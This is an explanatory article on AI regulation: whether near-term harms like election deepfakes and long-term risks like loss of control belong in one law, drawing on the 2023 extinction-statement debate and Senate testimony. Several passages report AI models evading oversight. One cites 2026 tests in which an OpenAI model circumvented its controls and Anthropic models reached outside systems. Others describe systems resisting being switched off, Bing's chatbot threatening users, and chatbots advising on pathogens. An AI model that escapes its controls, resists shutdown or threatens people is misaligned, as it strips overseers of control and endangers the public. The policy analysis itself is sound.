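# Whether and how to separate near-term and long-term AI risks in regulation

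## What counts as a near-term or a long-term AI risk

A near-term risk usually means a harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use now cause or could soon cause. Some of these harms are already happening, such as fraud with cloned voices, biased parole decisions and fake videos of politicians. A long-term risk is a harm that researchers expect from much more capable future systems, up to and including a loss of human control over them. Such harms are often severe and usually uncertain. Lawmakers need a way to tell the two kinds of risk apart when they decide whether to cover both in one set of rules or in several.

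Ireland's presidential election of October 2025 provides a test case. Days before the vote, a deepfake video on Facebook falsely showed one of the candidates, Catherine Connolly, announcing that she was withdrawing. A deepfake is an image, audio or video made or altered with AI that falsely appears to show a real person or event. This one imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and a real RTÉ newsreader. The Irish Times article *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that the video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views before Facebook's owner, Meta, removed it. According to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the fake within minutes. If both accounts are right,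 the video stayed up for hours after the commission noticed it.

Which list should a regulator put this on? The obvious answer is the near-term one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a public monitor of AI harms, and its entry on the video, the OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025), calls it an "incident", meaning a harm that has happened, as opposed to a "hazard", which might. (Software assigns these labels automatically, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an expert group with Chinese and British co-leads, so the label is weak evidence of how much harm the video did.)

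There is also a case for listing the Connolly video as a long-term risk. RTÉ's technology correspondent called it a "step up" from earlier fakes but found the presenters' lip movements "not great", as The National reported in *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race* (2025). Better systems will presumably make the lip movements more convincing. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* describes a more distant risk, that fake online personas running on advanced language models could corrupt the information on which democracies depend. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of AI policy in Africa, count electoral manipulation among near-term harms but argue that widespread disinformation can weaken democratic oversight and so make a later concentration of power more likely. On that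 view, the Connolly video is both a present harm and an early, small example of a much larger one.

### Where the two labels came from

Baum (2018) named the two camps in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*. "Futurists" hold that attention should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term, while "presentists" hold that it should go to existing and near-term AI. He traced the futurists back to the mathematician I.J. Good, who warned in 1965 of machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. Early predictions of human-level AI failed, and the field went through a quiet period known as the AI winter. Most researchers turned to narrow systems that did one job, which started the presentist mainstream.

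Two developments then made the quarrel public. Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, produced practical applications and made projections about the distant future seem less far-fetched. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more intelligent than humans. By 2016, presentists were complaining in the press that talk of such machines distracted from discrimination by systems already in use.

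According to Baum, many futurists reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be a great many of them. He found this ironic because the same principle of equality underlies opposition to racial bias, the presentists' leading example. Presentist researchers tend to prefer problems they can test, and some worry that they will lose respectability if they speculate. Baum proposed that everyone who cared about AI's effects on society, near or far, should unite against those who wanted to build AI for its own sake.

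Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described a similar split, with privacy and algorithmic bias on one side and "broad superhuman capabilities" on the other, and called it a mistake. They argued that research directions, policies and collaborations set up for today's problems could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so people worried about the long term have a stake in them. People working on present problems could also use the forecasting done by those focused on the long term. *Bridging the gap*, an article on AI policy, also tries to connect the two sides. It uses an idea from legal theory, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same measure without agreeing on why.

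The division has persisted despite these appeals, mostly under new names. Researchers now tend to speak of "AI ethics" (present harms, bias, injustice) and "AI safety" (dangerous capabilities, loss of control). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers from twelve large conferences and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field or the other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. Of these papers, 95.4% fell into the class "disengagement" and only 59 papers into "critical bridging", where the two sides work on a common problem while admitting their differences. They describe disengagement as a refusal to engage, but a paper gets the lowest engagement score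 simply for never mentioning the other field, and many specialised papers have no reason to mention it. Still, such widespread silence about the other field suggests that lawmakers will mostly hear from experts who know one half of the subject.

### Four dimensions inside the two labels

In 2020 two researchers at Oxford and Cambridge took the labels apart. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that people who used them were mixing four separate dimensions:

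- Capabilities: whether the concern is about current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society come at once or much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether people understand the issue fairly well or are still speculating.
- Extremity: whether the concern takes in harms of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

Each of these criteria is a matter of degree, and even careful authors have switched between them, sometimes within a single definition. In a 2017 career guide to AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced. A harm that today's systems cause slowly, over decades, fits neither definition.

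Inequality is the standard example of a problem that may be both near-term and long-term. Algorithms that rate prisoners for parole are already in use, and journalists have documented racial bias in them, so the problem is clearly near-term on capabilities and certainty. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether such injustices could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality in society. If they could, the problem is also long-term on the impacts dimension, and it may be extreme as well. The University of Cambridge page describes a scenario in which algorithmic bias, unemployment and the power of technology companies combine to lock in far greater global inequality than exists now. This is unsettled, and Baum thought it possible that present cases of racial bias would have limited long-term effect. The disagreement is about how long such effects persist, a factual question that is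 easy to skip once the problem is labelled "near-term". A regulator who classes the parole algorithm as a present harm may correct individual scores without examining their cumulative effect on inequality.

Conversely, part of a "long-term" risk has already been observed. In 2018, an AI system escaping its operators' control was a topic for futurists. The World Internet Conference report now cites real cases under its heading "Catastrophic and Existential Risks": during testing in 2026, an OpenAI model circumvented its controls and affected real infrastructure, and Anthropic's models reached outside systems because the test environments were misconfigured. These were not catastrophes, and the report still treats both the likelihood of a catastrophe and the conditions that might trigger one as uncertain.

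Of the four, certainty causes the most trouble when drawing up a list of risks. *Astra* (2026), a classification of AI risks for India, leaves out existential and catastrophic risks as speculative in that country's current conditions. It also leaves out economy-wide job losses because nobody can yet verify them in present deployments. The World Internet Conference report includes effects on jobs among those already building up. It cites Bank of Korea figures showing that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, with 268,000 of those jobs in industries highly exposed to AI. The bank could not isolate how much of the decline AI caused. The two groups of experts classify job losses differently because they require different amounts of proof.

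Calendar time doesn't separate the categories reliably either. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested 5 to 10 years as the "medium term", and the Cambridge page gives 5 to 15. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on AI and national security, defines the medium term as one to three years and the long term as anything beyond that. A harm four years away therefore falls before the medium term on Prunkl and Whittlestone's 2020 scale but is long-term on the 2025 one. A statute that used these terms without defining them would change in meaning as expectations changed.

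This mixture also leads to bad arguments. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded to Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important it was to work on the problem now and whether such work could achieve anything.

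The World Internet Conference report sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. A risk is more urgent if harm is already occurring, if it spreads quickly, or if there is little time to intervene. Its consequences depend on how widely the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. An urgent but fairly local harm, which probably includes the Connolly video, calls for rapid response. Wide effects that build up slowly call for monitoring, while urgent harms that are both wide and hard to reverse call for testing before release. This improves on "near" and "long" because it ties each category to a response. However, the report sets no numerical thresholds, and companies need to know in advance whether a law covers them.

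### Five ways of separating risks in law

Legislators therefore use cruder markers. There are five main ones, and a single law can combine several:

- By the date on which duties start: the European Union's AI Act has applied its duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and lawmakers can give other parts of an act a different start.
- By use: the same act sorts applications by level of risk, so that one piece of software can bring heavy duties in one setting and light ones in another.
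- By the capability of the model, or by the amount of computation that went into training it, whatever people later do with it.
- By severity of harm: some rules apply only to catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or very large damage, which some statutes define by number.
- By the institution in charge: in Ireland the Electoral Commission watched for the fake, the media regulator asked whether Meta had acted properly, and enforcement lay with the European Commission.

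The markers only partly match the four dimensions. One corresponds directly to capability, and severity stands in for extremity, but none sorts risks by certainty. Severity also requires a numerical threshold, and thresholds differ enormously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harms that affect around 10% of the world's population, a threshold that almost no disaster in history would meet.

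Rules based on capability introduce two terms that recur in nearly every law on the subject, "frontier model" and "compute threshold". A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, though each law sets its own legal test for one. A common test is a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of calculations (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model. A developer can count these calculations before anyone has used the model, but the count is only a stand-in for what the model can do. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) accepts technical stand-ins in law under three conditions: rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the potential harms. The World Internet Conference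 report defines frontier AI without a compute threshold.

AI laws usually require some kind of check on the models they cover. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as how many of a set of hacking tasks it completes, and can take place before or after release. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model behave badly to find weaknesses that a standard test would miss. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have all published one.

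An audit is an outside party's examination of whether a company meets a law, a standard or its own stated policy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside assessment of both a developer's systems and the truth of its safety claims, based on deep access to non-public information. The difference matters because an auditor who only compares a company with its own framework will pass a company that faithfully follows a weak one.

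Testing requirements are the main reason to think one law could cover both present and future risks. A duty to test each new frontier model before release applies to models that nobody has built yet, so legislators need not predict when a given danger will arrive. Someone still has to choose the tests, because a test for bioweapons knowledge will not show whether a model can produce fake news bulletins.

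## The 2023 dispute over whether future risks distract from present harms

In 2023 the old quarrel between presentists and futurists turned into a public argument about what lawmakers should spend their time on. It started on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. News reports such as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) put the executives in the headline. Most signatories were academics with no job in industry, according to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME essay by Brauner and Chan, two doctoral researchers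 who had helped to draft the statement and collect the signatures.

The Statement didn't call for neglecting present harms. Its preamble mentions "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", and in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks people were already grappling with. But the Statement's list of global priorities included extinction by AI and not discrimination by AI, which was bound to annoy people who worked on discrimination.

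Critics replied within a day. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a 2023 essay on the site fast.ai, argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that the world already had a pandemic and a war in Ukraine to deal with. It also argued that if the signatories really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. That is a fair challenge to the executives, but it has less force against an academic who expects the danger in ten or twenty years.

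In late June the journal Nature published an editorial called "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". (An existential risk is a threat to the survival of humanity or, in some definitions, to its long-term prospects.) *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main complaints: talk of doomsday encourages a race between nations to build AI, which benefits the companies developing it, and it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk and regulation.

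### The case for putting present harms first

According to *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023), the computer scientist Mark Riedl thought that because funding and attention are scarce, the Statement's focus on extinction implies that other harms "are not happening or are not of consequence". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that people take cues from each other about what to attend to, so one dramatic topic can take over a debate. The essay also suggests that work on present problems would reduce the long-term danger, since an AI system in charge of nuclear weapons is more likely to kill millions of people if it is flawed and not very intelligent.

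Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in a November 2023 New York Times op-ed, reprinted in the Star Tribune as *How much regulation of AI is too much?* (2023), that actual harm is a far better guide than imagined risk to how and when the state should intervene. In 2020, for example, thieves used an imitated voice to swindle a Japanese company in Hong Kong out of $35 million. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in a New Jersey jail because facial recognition software had misidentified him. Wu admitted that cases like these are less frightening than extinction, but they have real victims.

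Wu had two reasons to distrust rules about speculative risks. First, regulators may regulate the wrong technology. To fight piracy, Congress regulated digital audio tape extensively in 1992, and then the internet and the MP3 file made the format irrelevant. Wu thought large language models might also prove to be a fad. Three years later that looks like a poor guess, although it supports his point that people forecast technology badly. Second, early rules keep newcomers out, because start-ups usually can't pay lawyers to work through a complicated statute as large companies can.

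Wu's argument was mostly about which risks the state should address first. He accepted standardised testing and independent oversight of catastrophic risk, and he asked Congress to "keep an eye on hypothetical problems" while it acted decisively on impersonation and misinformation.

Many critics also suspected the companies' motives but disagreed about what they were. Nature's editors thought the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called the Statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's coming AI Act. An opinion piece in Scientific American complained that corporate labs used pseudoscientific reports to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios. Wu suspected nearly the opposite, that the largest companies favoured regulation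 because strict rules would leave them with fewer competitors. A company could want light rules for itself and heavy ones for its rivals, but the first theory predicts less regulation and the second predicts more. Neither theory explains why so many academics signed the Statement, and the companies could be right about the risks even if they were acting out of self-interest.

The most theoretical objection came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, in *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024). CEPS defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future should be the absolute priority for today's policymakers. Officials who assess a policy normally discount its future effects. They count a euro of benefit in ten years as less than a euro today, partly because of inflation and forgone opportunities, and partly because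 the benefit may never arrive. CEPS argued that longtermists in effect set the discount rate at zero. At that rate, the worst outcome in the far future outweighs everything else, because future people may vastly outnumber the living.

According to CEPS, a policymaker who accepts this has survival as her only goal and can no longer weigh it against education, jobs or healthy ecosystems. She would also overlook climate change, pandemics and conflict driven by disinformation, which CEPS considers more tangible threats to human survival, and how AI might help against them. The think tank preferred the AI Act, with its concrete rules for AI in hiring, healthcare and public administration.

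The argument from discounting is strong if the harm is centuries away. A harm of size V that arrives in t years has a present value of V/(1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At 3% a year, a harm keeps about 5% of its weight if it is a century away, 55% if it is 20 years away, and 86% if it is 5 years away. According to Brauner and Chan, Hinton expected AI to surpass human cognitive abilities broadly in 5 to 20 years. On that timetable, most of the people at risk are already alive, so worrying about them doesn't require a theory about future generations. The rest of CEPS's objection is that the harm may never happen, which is a dispute about evidence.

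### The case for giving severe risks their own rules

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thought that *Nature*'s editors had forgotten a basic principle of safety. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His reply with Connelly, *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), was in circulation by 22 July, and in a later article he called the principle "big bang, low bar". People already accept different standards of proof for different mistakes. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, while emergency rooms treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks to avoid missing a real one.

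Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers had warned for hours that seals in the booster rockets could fail in freezing weather, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill eight billion people.

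Researchers' own estimates are far above that limit. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. These are guesses, and a one-off risk isn't strictly comparable with a risk per flight. Still, the median guess would have to be about 500,000 times too high for AI to meet the aviation standard. A well-known objection to this kind of reasoning, called Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by claiming that it might cause a big enough disaster. Price accepts the objection in general, but replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are very far from tiny.

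Irreversibility also makes Wu's rule hard to apply. A court can compensate a man who was wrongly jailed, and a legislature can then fix the law, but nobody can do either after an extinction. A regulator who must first point to a documented harm would act too late. A law on severe risks therefore has to let the state act on forecasts and test results, but that standard would be worryingly loose for, say, a law on what people may post about candidates. This is a good reason to keep the two kinds of law separate. Sætra and Danaher give another. The AI Act presumes that the gravity of a risk depends on where people deploy a system, and they think this is insufficient for understanding all AI risk. A system that its operators can't control might be dangerous whatever its official use.

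Brauner and Chan also argue that even a couple of decades is little time to build the global institutions that such a technology would need. In the Center for AI Safety press release, Hendrycks compared AI risks with pandemics, which the public paid little attention to before COVID-19. Wu's counterexample was the year 2000 computer bug, on which the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars. People still disagree about whether that money was wasted or was the reason so little went wrong, and successful preparation against AI risks would leave the same doubt.

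None of this shows how much to spend. Price's principle is a standard for taking a risk seriously, which demands much less than passing a statute about it. Price wanted short-term and long-term risks handled together because he thought a combined approach would avoid wasteful specialisation when time and money are limited.

### The case for one set of rules

In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), the American law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin go further, arguing that serious AI harms, present or future, call for oversight at every major stage: design, training, deployment and fine-tuning (further training) after deployment. They see many of the steps that reduce present harms as important first steps towards controlling more advanced systems. Screening models before release because of today's harms also gives the government a chance to catch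 a dangerous one. Rules on how companies are owned and run help make them obey existing law, and may also keep them from racing to release unsafe models. Through legal liability for accidents with self-driving cars, developers learn to test carefully in new environments. Once laws like these exist, legislators can amend them for new threats instead of writing new ones.

Red teaming is their clearest example. Testers who try to make a model produce toxic text also learn how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, how easily people can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains.

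Brauner and Chan argue that the same tools can work on present and future harms because the harms share causes. One is that developers don't know how to build systems that reliably do what they intend. An American health system meant to allocate care by need, but its algorithm used past costs as a stand-in for need. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. Futurists fear that a system powerful enough to resist correction could also be given a slightly wrong goal. The other shared cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority, in the name of efficiency, replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan want independent auditors to examine how AI labs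 work. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and the two think audits could also catch systems that undermine human control. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) supports their view with a philosophical argument against any sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

Suppose a regulator can pay for 1,000 hours of red teaming. An hour spent on nerve agents can't be spent on fake election videos. Using red teaming for both risks saves money on staff, legal powers and access to models, but the regulator still has to decide how to divide the hours.

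Sætra and Danaher propose making this choice with the methods companies use for ordinary risks. An analyst places each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at extremely high likelihood but lower impact. Responses should then be proportionate to the level of risk and fit together as a whole. An organisation can tolerate each risk, treat it, transfer it to someone else or terminate the activity that causes it. A chemical company routinely does this when it prevents spills this year and also plans for the decline of its business model.

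This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the budget either. If money is divided according to likelihood multiplied by impact, a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction comes to eight million expected deaths and takes nearly all of it, while a one-in-a-billion chance comes to eight deaths and gets almost nothing. The division therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. The "scope for further improvement in control", also on Sætra and Danaher's list, is more useful because a regulator can at least ask what the next euro would achieve. A small sum spent on monitoring severe risks might do more good, or less, than the same sum added to a well-funded programme on bias.

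Some critics would refuse to fill in a risk matrix. Emily Bender, a linguist, has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the preoccupation with extinction to an ideology rooted in eugenics. Sætra and Danaher concede that a risk matrix won't persuade these critics, but they see a slim chance of cooperation on a few specific measures, such as audits of algorithms. This would be an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind described earlier.

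The politics may be harder still. Tokson and colleagues expect catastrophic risk to bring attention, money and new supporters to a broad law, including people who don't normally care about privacy or discrimination. They give no example of a bill that passed in this way. A broad bill also collects opponents. Employers may fight the clause on hiring software, banks the clause on credit scoring, and open-source developers the clause on releasing models, and each group can try to sink the whole bill over its own clause. (A narrow bill isn't safe either: California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic harms.)

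It is also unclear how many supporters the fear of extinction attracts. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), from several campaign and policy groups, report that messages centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, but that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The groups have a professional interest in finding messages that work, so they are probably careful about this question. If they are right, most public support for a joint law would have to come from concern about present harms.

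### Evidence on distraction

The claim that concern about future risks distracts from present harms is about cause and effect, and in 2023 most people simply asserted or denied it. Swoboda and colleagues broke it into steps. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. These effects then supposedly draw effort away from present harms. For the first step, Swoboda and colleagues found a correlation but no evidence of causation. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. More investment could also fund work on both kinds of risk. Their analysis shows that a causal link lacks evidence, but doesn't rule one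 out. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development.

Hoes and Gilardi tested part of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

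The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests (the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance).

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (scale 1–5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (scale 1–5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
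| Likelihood of immediate harms (scale 1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (scale 1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If reading about existential risks distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). This effect did not appear in Study 3, which was larger but had no British participants, so an effect limited to Britain remains possible. In Study 1, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harms as well. Participants in Study 3 considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

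The paper's title is more definite than these results. Hoes and Gilardi also state without qualification, in the introduction and discussion, that reading about existential risk does not reduce concern for immediate harms. They are more careful when reporting the results, where they conclude that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* drops this caution and treats the study as proof that the common claim about distraction is false.

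It can't prove that, because the critics' complaint was mainly about institutions. Reading five headlines in one sitting is weak exposure compared with months of news coverage and lobbying. Participants can also give every harm a high score, whereas a committee with one free week has to choose. A legislator may worry about deepfakes as much as before and still give that week to superintelligence, because of who asked for a meeting or which witnesses were available. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against simple distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. A proper test would compare what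 legislators do with their time, for instance by briefing a random selection of them on extinction and then counting the hearings they request.

The laws and orders of the period provide some weak evidence on whether future risks distracted from present harms. The American executive order of October 2023 came five months after the Statement and covered everything from everyday fraud to weapons of mass destruction, as Wu noted. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, alluded to human extinction in a speech that September, yet CEPS was relieved to find no trace of it in the AI Act. Both texts evidently still addressed present harms, but nobody knows what either would have contained without the Statement.

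Experts, who often advise legislators, don't divide neatly into two camps when surveyed. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of specialists in European AI governance, several volunteered that near- and mid-term risks worried them more than existential risks. Respondents' leading concerns for democratic societies were concentration of power (55%) and disinformation (46%). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from around the world each picked the three areas of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). The question covered only five years, so the experts who chose weapons or dangerous capabilities were treating them as near-term risks.

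## The 2023 Senate hearing that proposed one testing regime for all AI risks

On 25 July 2023, while people were still arguing over the Statement on AI Risk, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned three of the Statement's signatories: Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, professors of computer science at Montreal and Berkeley. None of the Statement's critics testified, but senators still asked about more than extinction. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes questions about fake election videos, phone scams, musicians' income and the Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for ChatGPT for less than $4 an hour.

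Four days earlier, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and said he wanted to use the hearing to write real laws.

### Amodei's three periods

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks into three "buckets":

- Short-term risks exist in current systems or soon will. They include bias, factual errors, misinformation, and violations of privacy and copyright.
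- Medium-term risks arrive in two to three years, when models may be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction. Biology worried him most, but he also named cyberattacks, chemistry and nuclear technology.
- Long-term risks concern "where AI is ultimately going". As systems act more on their own, people may find them harder to control, and at the extreme such a system could threaten humanity as a whole.

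Amodei gave a date only for medium-term risks. He defined short-term risks by what current systems do and long-term risks by how autonomous future systems become. Prunkl and Whittlestone had criticized mixing criteria in this way three years earlier. Amodei conceded that effects on employment don't fit neatly into one period and probably look different in each. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* lists employment twice, first among the risks of current systems, with substantial dislocation likely in the medium term, and again among the consequences of general-purpose AI, meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant ability.

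The witnesses also gave different timings for other risks, although they agreed on most of what Congress should do. In his opening statement, Bengio called discrimination an immediate risk, disinformation a "growing" one, and loss of control over superhuman AI a future one. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) gives more detail on the severe risks.

| Risk | Amodei | Bengio | Russell |
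|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Short-term | Growing | A risk of current systems |
| Help with biological weapons | Two to three years away | Already possible, and easier with future systems | A new category, now emerging |
| Loss of control | Long-term, no date in writing | Possible in as little as a few years | Comes with general-purpose AI, date very hard to predict |

Bengio's description of disinformation as a growing risk is probably the most useful one for a legislator. It implies that the harm exists now and that a rule written for this year's fakes may not work on next year's. Calling the risk "short-term" could suggest that one law will deal with it.

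In his written testimony, Bengio grouped the major harms by cause. Someone may deliberately use AI as a weapon, a tool may fail or discriminate without anyone intending it, or a system may resist being switched off because of how it pursues a goal. Like Brauner and Chan, he thought some present and future harms come from developers' inability to specify exactly what they want. He therefore asked for laws against "all current and anticipated risks", with more scrutiny for the more severe ones, without needing to say when each would arrive.

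The timelines for different risks were easy to confuse at the hearing. Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", and mentioned new viruses and toxic chemicals in the same remark. Amodei's estimate of two to three years was for people misusing AI for biology, and he thought truly autonomous systems would take longer. Bengio replied that superhuman AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away.

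### The evidence for the medium-term warning

Amodei spent most of his time on the medium-term risks because he thought them imminent and severe. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether its models could help someone misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. The study found that the models of 2023 could supply some of that knowledge, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected a substantial risk that, unless developers added safeguards, models would supply all the missing knowledge within two to three years, enabling many more people to carry out a large attack.

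He based this on the pace of progress. He testified that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling every year. He suggested multiplying the three, which gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. These figures measure what goes into a model. Predicting a specific skill from them, such as telling a beginner why an experiment has failed, requires the further assumption that the skill will improve along with these inputs.

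The senators couldn't check the biology study either. Amodei described it only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings. It makes sense to keep instructions that might help a terrorist secret, but this left an unpublished study, by a company with an interest in any resulting law, as the main evidence for the most urgent risk.

Russell cited publicly available work on an exercise with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and offer advice on how to make them. The organisers concluded that the usual way of training chatbots to refuse harmful requests was inadequate. The exercise didn't show whether the students could then do the laboratory work.

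### The questions on elections and deepfakes

Blumenthal asked each witness about the immediate threats to the 2024 election. Amodei named misinformation, deepfakes and propaganda. The companies had promised to watermark AI-generated audio and images with a signal that software can detect, and Amodei wanted the law to require a visible label as well. Russell was more worried about personalised disinformation. He said someone could feed a system everything a person had written on social media, have it design a campaign for that person, and do the same "for a million people before lunch".

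Bengio pointed out that not everyone would obey a labelling law. Anyone could take a model that a company had made public and cheaply retrain it to behave like a troll. He admitted that he didn't know how to fix this, but suggested that governments stop companies from making more large models public.

Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill to require labels on AI-made election material, but she doubted a label would be enough. Voters might watch an entire fake video of Joe Biden or Donald Trump before seeing a small notice. Russell proposed a big red frame around any machine-made image and compared it to the rules that require credit card companies to print interest rates prominently. Klobuchar answered that a credit card offer is hardly comparable to a false report of a nuclear explosion.

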